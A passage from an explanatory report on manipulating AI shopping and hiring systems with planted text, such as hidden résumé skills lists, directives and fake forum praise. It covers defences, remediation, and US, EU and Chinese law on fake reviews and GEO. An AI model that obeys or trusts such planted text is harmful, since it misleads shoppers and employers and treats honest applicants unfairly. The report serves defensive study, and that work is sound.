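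In hiring, the job requirements should come only from the employer's own file and go to the ranking step separately from the résumé. If the résumé is reduced to a form, there is no field for text meant to relax the requirements. But the form also leaves out other things that don't fit it, such as an unusual career that would suit the job well.

A form can't tell whether an entry is true. An applicant can enter ten years of experience as easily as three, and a hidden skills list fits neatly into a skills field. The only direct remedy is to compare the entry with a record that its author doesn't control:

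| Claim | Independent record | What the record can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| "10,000 sold this month" | The shop's own sales count | Whether the kettle is good |
| "Nearly silent" | A laboratory's noise reading | Whether this particular kettle has a fault |
| A nursing licence | The licensing body's register | How well the applicant works |
| Five years with an employer | Confirmation from that employer | What the applicant achieved there |

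Checking every claim would take too long, but most claims don't affect the result. The operator can use removal tests to find the ones that do, and needs to check only those.

When no record exists, the system can leave the claim out of the ranking and attribute it in the answer, for example by writing that the maker calls the kettle quiet. This is unfair to honest sellers without test results, but they can fix that by having the kettle tested, whereas a seller can't make a model learn a new brand name. Neither Luo and Chen nor Mu and colleagues tested outside records, so we don't know how much manipulation such checks would stop or what drawbacks they would have.

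### People near the cut-off

Mu and colleagues recommend sending difficult cases to a person. Review is most useful close to the cut-off, where a little planted text can change who gets an interview. In the earlier example, Brandt's hidden skills list added four points, which gave Brandt a score of 75 and the last interview. If an employer expects planted text to add as many as four points, a recruiter should read every résumé that passed with a score of 75 to 79 and the next few below the cut-off. In the example, these are Brandt and Marsh, who passed, and Teller and Iyer, who didn't.

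The recruiter should read the résumé as it appears on the page, before seeing the model's score or explanation. Brandt's extra skills are not on the visible page, so the recruiter would have no reason to give credit for them. Planted text can also affect the explanation, and a recruiter who starts from it may simply agree with the model.

This review won't catch a convincing false job entry, and it misses anyone whose planted text added far more than four points. An employer can catch some of those cases by also reviewing a random sample from the top of the list. People disagree about candidates, so a second reader is useful when the first wants to overturn the ranking.

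### Matching the defence to the text

These defences address different kinds of planted text, so an operator will usually need more than one. The entries for rendered pages, fixed fields, outside records and human review are inferred from how those methods work, not from tests of how well they work.

| Defence | Visible claims | Visible directives | Hidden text | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
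| Warning in the prompt | Made shopping results worse | Not tested separately | Helped in résumés, but not against relaxed requirements | More honest applicants rejected |
| Only brands the model knows | Stops unknown brands, not famous ones | Same | Same | About two-thirds of legitimate recommendations |
| Agreement between pages | Works until enough pages agree | Same | Same | About two-thirds of legitimate recommendations |
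| Editorial pages first | Small improvement | Not tested | Not tested | Fewer chances for businesses known mainly from forums |
| Training to separate instructions from data | Little or no protection | Helps | Helps mainly against directives | More honest applicants rejected in the résumé test |
| Answering from each page separately | Helps if honest pages agree and outnumber planted ones | Same | Same | Slower answers and weaker comparisons |
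| Reading rendered pages | No protection | No protection | Removes most of it | Reading errors and lost page content |
| Fixed fields | Removes vague praise, not false facts | Removes most of them | Removes directives, not false facts | Loses information that doesn't fit the form |
| Outside records | Catches false claims that someone can check | No protection | Catches false claims that someone can check | Time, and a disadvantage for sellers without records |
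| Human review near the cut-off | Catches some | Catches most that the reader sees | Gives it no credit if the reader uses the visible page | Staff time and disagreement between readers |

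## Acting on a finding: removal, rejection and the law

After an operator traces the Venlow's first place to the forum reply, or an employer finds the hidden skills list in Brandt's résumé, somebody has to correct the result and decide what to do about the author. It is best to contact the author late in the process, because a complaint may prompt them to delete the evidence.

### From the evidence to the people affected

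Before contacting anyone, the operator should save the whole forum thread, the account's other posts with their dates, and the logged answer. An employer needs the original PDF, the extracted text, and a record of how the file arrived, since an agency or a conversion program may have added the hidden words. Recording a hash, a short code that is calculated from a file's contents and changes if they change, helps show later that the saved copy has not been altered.

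The operator can then block the text from the live system and rerun the question without it. Blocking is easy to reverse and doesn't require accusing anyone. If the ranking stays the same, it needs no correction, although someone may still need to deal with the author.

If the ranking changes, the correction has to cover every affected answer, not only the one that prompted the complaint. The log shows which other kettle questions retrieved the thread after the reply appeared. The employer reranks all the applicants, which puts Teller back in fourth place and earns him an interview. If Brandt has already been interviewed, the simplest remedy is to add a fifth interview for Teller, but once someone has started the job, there may be no good remedy.

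A shop that wants to penalise the Venlow's maker needs evidence that the maker wrote the reply or paid for it. Otherwise, a competitor could get the maker banned by planting praise for the Venlow and reporting it. Without that evidence, the shop can still ignore the reply.

The forum's moderators should hear about the reply because they can delete it and may have account records the operator can't see. Shoppers who bought the Venlow on the assistant's advice should hear while they can still return it, and Teller should learn why the invitation came late. These messages should claim only what the tests established. Tests can usually show that a text changed a ranking, but not who planted it.

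Deleting the original may not be enough, because reposts and cached copies can keep a false claim in circulation. Chen and Zhu (2026), competition-law researchers at Nankai University, make this point in their commentary *厘清GEO“优化”与“投毒”边界* and recommend testing repeatedly over time instead of relying on one clean answer. If the claim still affected 5% of answers, ten tests would miss it 60% of the time, and a 95% chance of seeing it at least once would require 59 tests.

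### Reject, ignore or ask

An employer has three main ways to treat an applicant whose résumé contains hidden text:

| Response | Applicant who hid the text | Applicant who didn't know about it | Cost to the employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic rejection | Loses the chance of a job | Loses the chance of a job, probably without learning why | Almost none at first, but good applicants lost |
| Scoring only the visible résumé | Loses the advantage | Loses nothing | Software that separates visible from hidden text |
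| Asking the applicant | Has to explain | Can explain | Staff time, and some untrue answers |

Automatic rejection can turn away applicants who did not try to manipulate the system. At the precision Zhang and colleagues measured, rejecting all 2,030 résumés that their cheaper detector flagged would turn away about 280 people because of accidents of layout or file conversion. A better detector would reduce that number, but it would still correctly flag hidden text added by an applicant's template, recruiter or résumé-sending service, and the employer would wrongly reject the applicant for it.

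The US law firm Mintz advises employers in *AI Prompt Injections* not to let AI tools make or finalise screening decisions on their own. In a podcast, *The Risks of AI Prompt Injections in the Workplace*, the firm's lawyers also recommend teaching recruiters when to escalate a suspicious file and checking that an applicant's credentials are real.

Scoring the visible résumé is the best default. Asking the applicant about the hidden text is also worthwhile if they would still get an interview or if the text claims something important, such as a degree. The recruiter can show them the passage, ask how it got there, and compare it with the visible page. A hidden list that repeats skills shown elsewhere is much less serious than a degree the applicant never earned. Rejection for dishonesty is fair once there is evidence that the applicant knowingly tried to deceive the employer.

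### Dishonesty or self-defence?

The case for treating hidden text as dishonest is that the applicant shows one résumé to the recruiter and another to the software, which harms somebody like Teller. Mintz describes the hidden claims in real résumés as fabricated skills and phantom credentials, which would make the dishonesty clear. But a detector shows only that text is hidden, and some of those skills may be real.

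The opposing view is that applicants are responding to a process they can't see. Software may reject a qualified buyer who wrote "negotiated with suppliers" because the employer was looking for "vendor management", without anyone learning of the mistake. Chen and Xiao's tests, in which a résumé's presentation alone often changed the result, partly support this view.

This is a good reason for employers to publish their screening criteria and let rejected applicants ask for a human review. It is a weaker excuse for hiding text, since the buyer could write "vendor management" in visible text, where a recruiter could question it. But it is also a reason not to treat every hidden keyword as proof of bad character.

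### Hiring law

The EU's AI Act classes hiring systems as high-risk. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to withstand outsiders' attempts to alter their output by exploiting weaknesses. These attempts include inputs designed to make a model err, which seems to describe instructions hidden in a résumé. That description fits an invented job listed in ordinary type less well, because the model is supposed to read that text and the problem is that nobody checked the claim.

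None of these duties is binding yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) applies them to hiring systems from 2 December 2027. The earlier date was 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review. Systems already on the market by the new date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private employer could therefore keep using an older, unchanged screening system that never becomes subject to the Article 15 duties.

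Since 2018, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation has restricted fully automated decisions that significantly affect people. Its preamble gives online recruiting without human intervention as an example. An employer whose software rejects all flagged résumés before a person reads them would have difficulty justifying this under the regulation.

US rules on automated hiring are mostly about discrimination. New York City requires a bias audit of an automated hiring tool within the year before its use, and notice to candidates. The audit compares selection rates between groups, so a tool could pass even if any applicant could manipulate it. Since October 2025, California has required employers to keep data from automated hiring decisions for four years, which should help anyone who later has to reconstruct a manipulated shortlist. Automatic rejection could itself be discriminatory if conversion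 errors mostly affected one group, such as people whose names use unusual characters.

Neither the AI Act nor these two US rules specify what an employer should do with a résumé that contains planted text. In the nearest case, Mintz reports, a Brazilian court fined two lawyers who had put white text in a petition that directed the court's AI system not to challenge the petition. Lawyers owe duties to a court that applicants don't owe to an employer, so the case is a poor guide to hiring.

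### Fake reviews in American and European law

For products, the most relevant US rule is the Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) Consumer Reviews Rule, which took effect in October 2024. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Issues Warning Letters for Violations of Consumer Reviews Rule*, the rule prohibits fake reviews, reviews that misrepresent the reviewer's experience, and reviews by insiders who don't disclose their connection. The penalty can reach $53,088 per violation, so a hundred fake reviews could in theory cost more than $5 million.

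Whether a review breaks the rule depends on who wrote it and whether the experience it describes is real. The rule would probably apply if the Venlow's maker wrote the forum reply while posing as a customer, even if the maker wrote it only for chatbots. The rule also prohibits a business from passing off a site it controls as a source of independent reviews. A list on Shopify's site that puts Shopify first seems allowed under that provision, as long as readers can see whose site it is. A hidden request to list the Venlow first isn't a review, so the FTC would have to rely on its general power over unfair and deceptive practices.

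Enforcement began slowly. By December 2025, the FTC had alleged a violation in one case, against Growth Cave, and sent ten warning letters, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). In April 2026 it accused TruHeight, which sells supplements said to make children taller, of using reviews written by its own employees. Frankfurt Kurnit's *It's a Tall Tale* adds that bots posing as customers commented on the company's Facebook and Instagram pages. The FTC has since finalised a $4 million judgment, of which TruHeight and its principals must pay $750,000 because they can't afford the rest. LexBlog's *FTC and DOJ Continue Focus on Consumer Reviews Rule* (2026) reports that a complaint against Premium Home Service followed in May.

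The TruHeight case was about reviews written to persuade people, so it doesn't settle how the rule applies to text written for AI systems. It does show that the FTC will act against the kind of false identity that planted forum replies often require.

In the EU, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive forbids traders from posing as consumers and from submitting or commissioning false consumer reviews or endorsements. It lists these practices as unlawful in all circumstances, so a regulator doesn't have to prove that they affected anyone's purchase. Hidden instructions to AI models are not on the list. A regulator would have to argue that the instructions were likely to distort an ordinary consumer's decision, even though only the model read them. That argument seems reasonable, but it is less certain to succeed than a case about a fake review.

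### China's fines

After the CCTV broadcast about the Apollo-9, Chinese regulators used existing law to punish companies for text planted to influence AI answers. *Regulating AI Marketing in China*, from GALA, an alliance of advertising lawyers, lists the main statutes, which cover advertising, unfair competition and consumer rights.

In June 2026 a district regulator in Beijing fined Baifu Technology, a GEO vendor, 50,000 yuan, or about $7,000. Yang (2026) reports in *虚假宣传GEO服务，自己制作牌匾送自己，百付科技被市监部门罚款5万元* that investigators found Baifu had published a made-up AI search result that gave it a score of 99.6 and a 49% market share. Baifu had adapted the figures from competitors' advertising and placed them on several platforms to raise its position in AI search. It had also paid 2,400 yuan for six award plaques that hung on its office wall. Baifu apologised and said that the case concerned only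 its own advertising, not its work for clients.

A regulator in Shenzhen fined another small vendor the same amount, 50,000 yuan, for mass-producing false rankings, according to IT之家's *给AI植入广告涉“虚假宣传”，深圳一家GEO服务商被市场监管局处以5万元罚款* (2026). For a vendor with 200 clients, like one in the CCTV programme, that comes to 250 yuan per client and may be little more than a business expense.

A court in Hangzhou ordered two companies to pay 100,000 yuan in damages and stop offering AI tools that wrote fake recommendations for a social media platform, according to the OECD's *China's First AI-Generated Fake Review Case Ruled* (2026). The tools misled human readers rather than AI systems, so the ruling is only indirectly relevant to planted text.

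The connection between China's national campaign and planted text is less clear. On 30 April 2026, the internet regulator announced a four-month campaign against AI misuse. Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026) mentions disinformation, harm to minors and the security of training data, but not generative engine optimization (GEO). MLex's *China broadens AI cleanup campaign to target new security risks* (2026) says the campaign also covered AI data poisoning, a term that Chinese officials and journalists often use for both planted web pages and corrupted training data. Market regulators imposed the fines in Beijing and Shenzhen, so those fines are not evidence of what the campaign achieved.

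According to Chen and Zhu, if a company invents a ranking, a Chinese regulator doesn't need to prove that an AI system repeated it or that a shopper believed it, though such evidence may affect the size of the penalty. A charge of using technical means to disrupt an AI service requires more than proof that an assistant quoted a false page. They regard GEO that uses true, checkable information as ordinary competition, even when a company publishes the information repeatedly.

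Accurate but selective claims are harder to judge. A vendor might flood the web with accurate statements about the Venlow's low noise and never mention that its handle gets hot. Ge (2026), in *On the Economic Law Regulation of Generative Engine Optimization*, proposes judging GEO by truthfulness, transparency, legitimacy and proportionality, which would let a court consider the whole campaign instead of each sentence. Pentzek (2026), in *China Wrote The First GEO Rulebook After A TV Scandal*, reports that China's new voluntary standards for GEO cover visibility measurements, contracts, pricing and manipulation. The standards may be most useful to clients who want to write such terms into a contract.

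### What Google prohibits

Google now defines spam to include attempts to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search. Offending sites may rank lower or disappear from the results. The policy bans white text on a white background, text positioned off the screen, and pages that show search engines something different from what visitors see. It permits menus that open with a click and descriptions for screen readers, although these legitimate uses complicate checks for hidden text.

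Several of the other bans apply to the paid-article trade, including those on mass-produced pages with little value and on paid articles whose links are meant to improve a site's ranking. The forum reply about the Venlow is a harder case because the policy's example of forum spam is comments with promotional links, and the reply contains no link. Google would have to rely on the general ban on manipulation, and would need some way to tell the reply from a satisfied customer's.

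Google added the words about AI responses on 15 May 2026. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) describes the change as a clarification that applies existing rules. It is hard to tell how strictly Google enforces these rules against text planted for AI answers. According to the headline of Search Engine Roundtable's *Google*, a spam update finished in June 2026, but this doesn't show whether any site lost its place in an AI answer as a result.

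### When an agent has already paid

If a shopping agent buys the Venlow kettle because of an invented sales figure, the shopper usually has to pay for it. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which software can make a contract for a person who never reviewed the deal. The simplest remedy is to send the kettle back. EU consumers can cancel most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason, though they may have to pay the return postage. US federal law has no general equivalent, so an American shopper often depends on the shop's policy.

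If returning the kettle isn't possible, the shopper could try to recover the loss from someone else:

| Who might pay | Argument for | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The seller | Invented the figure to win the sale | The agent relied on the figure, but the shopper never saw it |
| The shop | Published the listing and profited from the sale | May not have known that the figure was false |
| The company that runs the agent | Its software chose the kettle without checking the claim | Its terms may limit liability, and somebody else planted the text |

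The law on planted text is unsettled. In a related case in 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares, rejecting the airline's argument that it was not responsible for what the chatbot said. The decision would help a shopper misled by a shop's own assistant, but the case did not involve information planted by an outsider.

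Chen and Zhu suggest dividing responsibility for GEO abuses according to each party's control, gain, fault and ability to foresee the harm. They reject both automatic immunity for AI companies and full liability whenever a company's system cites a false page. The same approach would make sense for a shopper's loss. The seller who invented the sales figure would be the first to pay, and the agent's operator would deserve more of the blame if the shop published a true count that the agent ignored.

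Most shoppers will never make such a claim, because they won't know about the planted text and the amounts are small. In the earlier comparison, the shopper lost $2 by buying the Venlow instead of the Ossel. If 50,000 people did the same, they would lose $100,000 in total, but none would have a reason to sue. A regulator or the shop would have to recover that money or stop the seller from planting text again.
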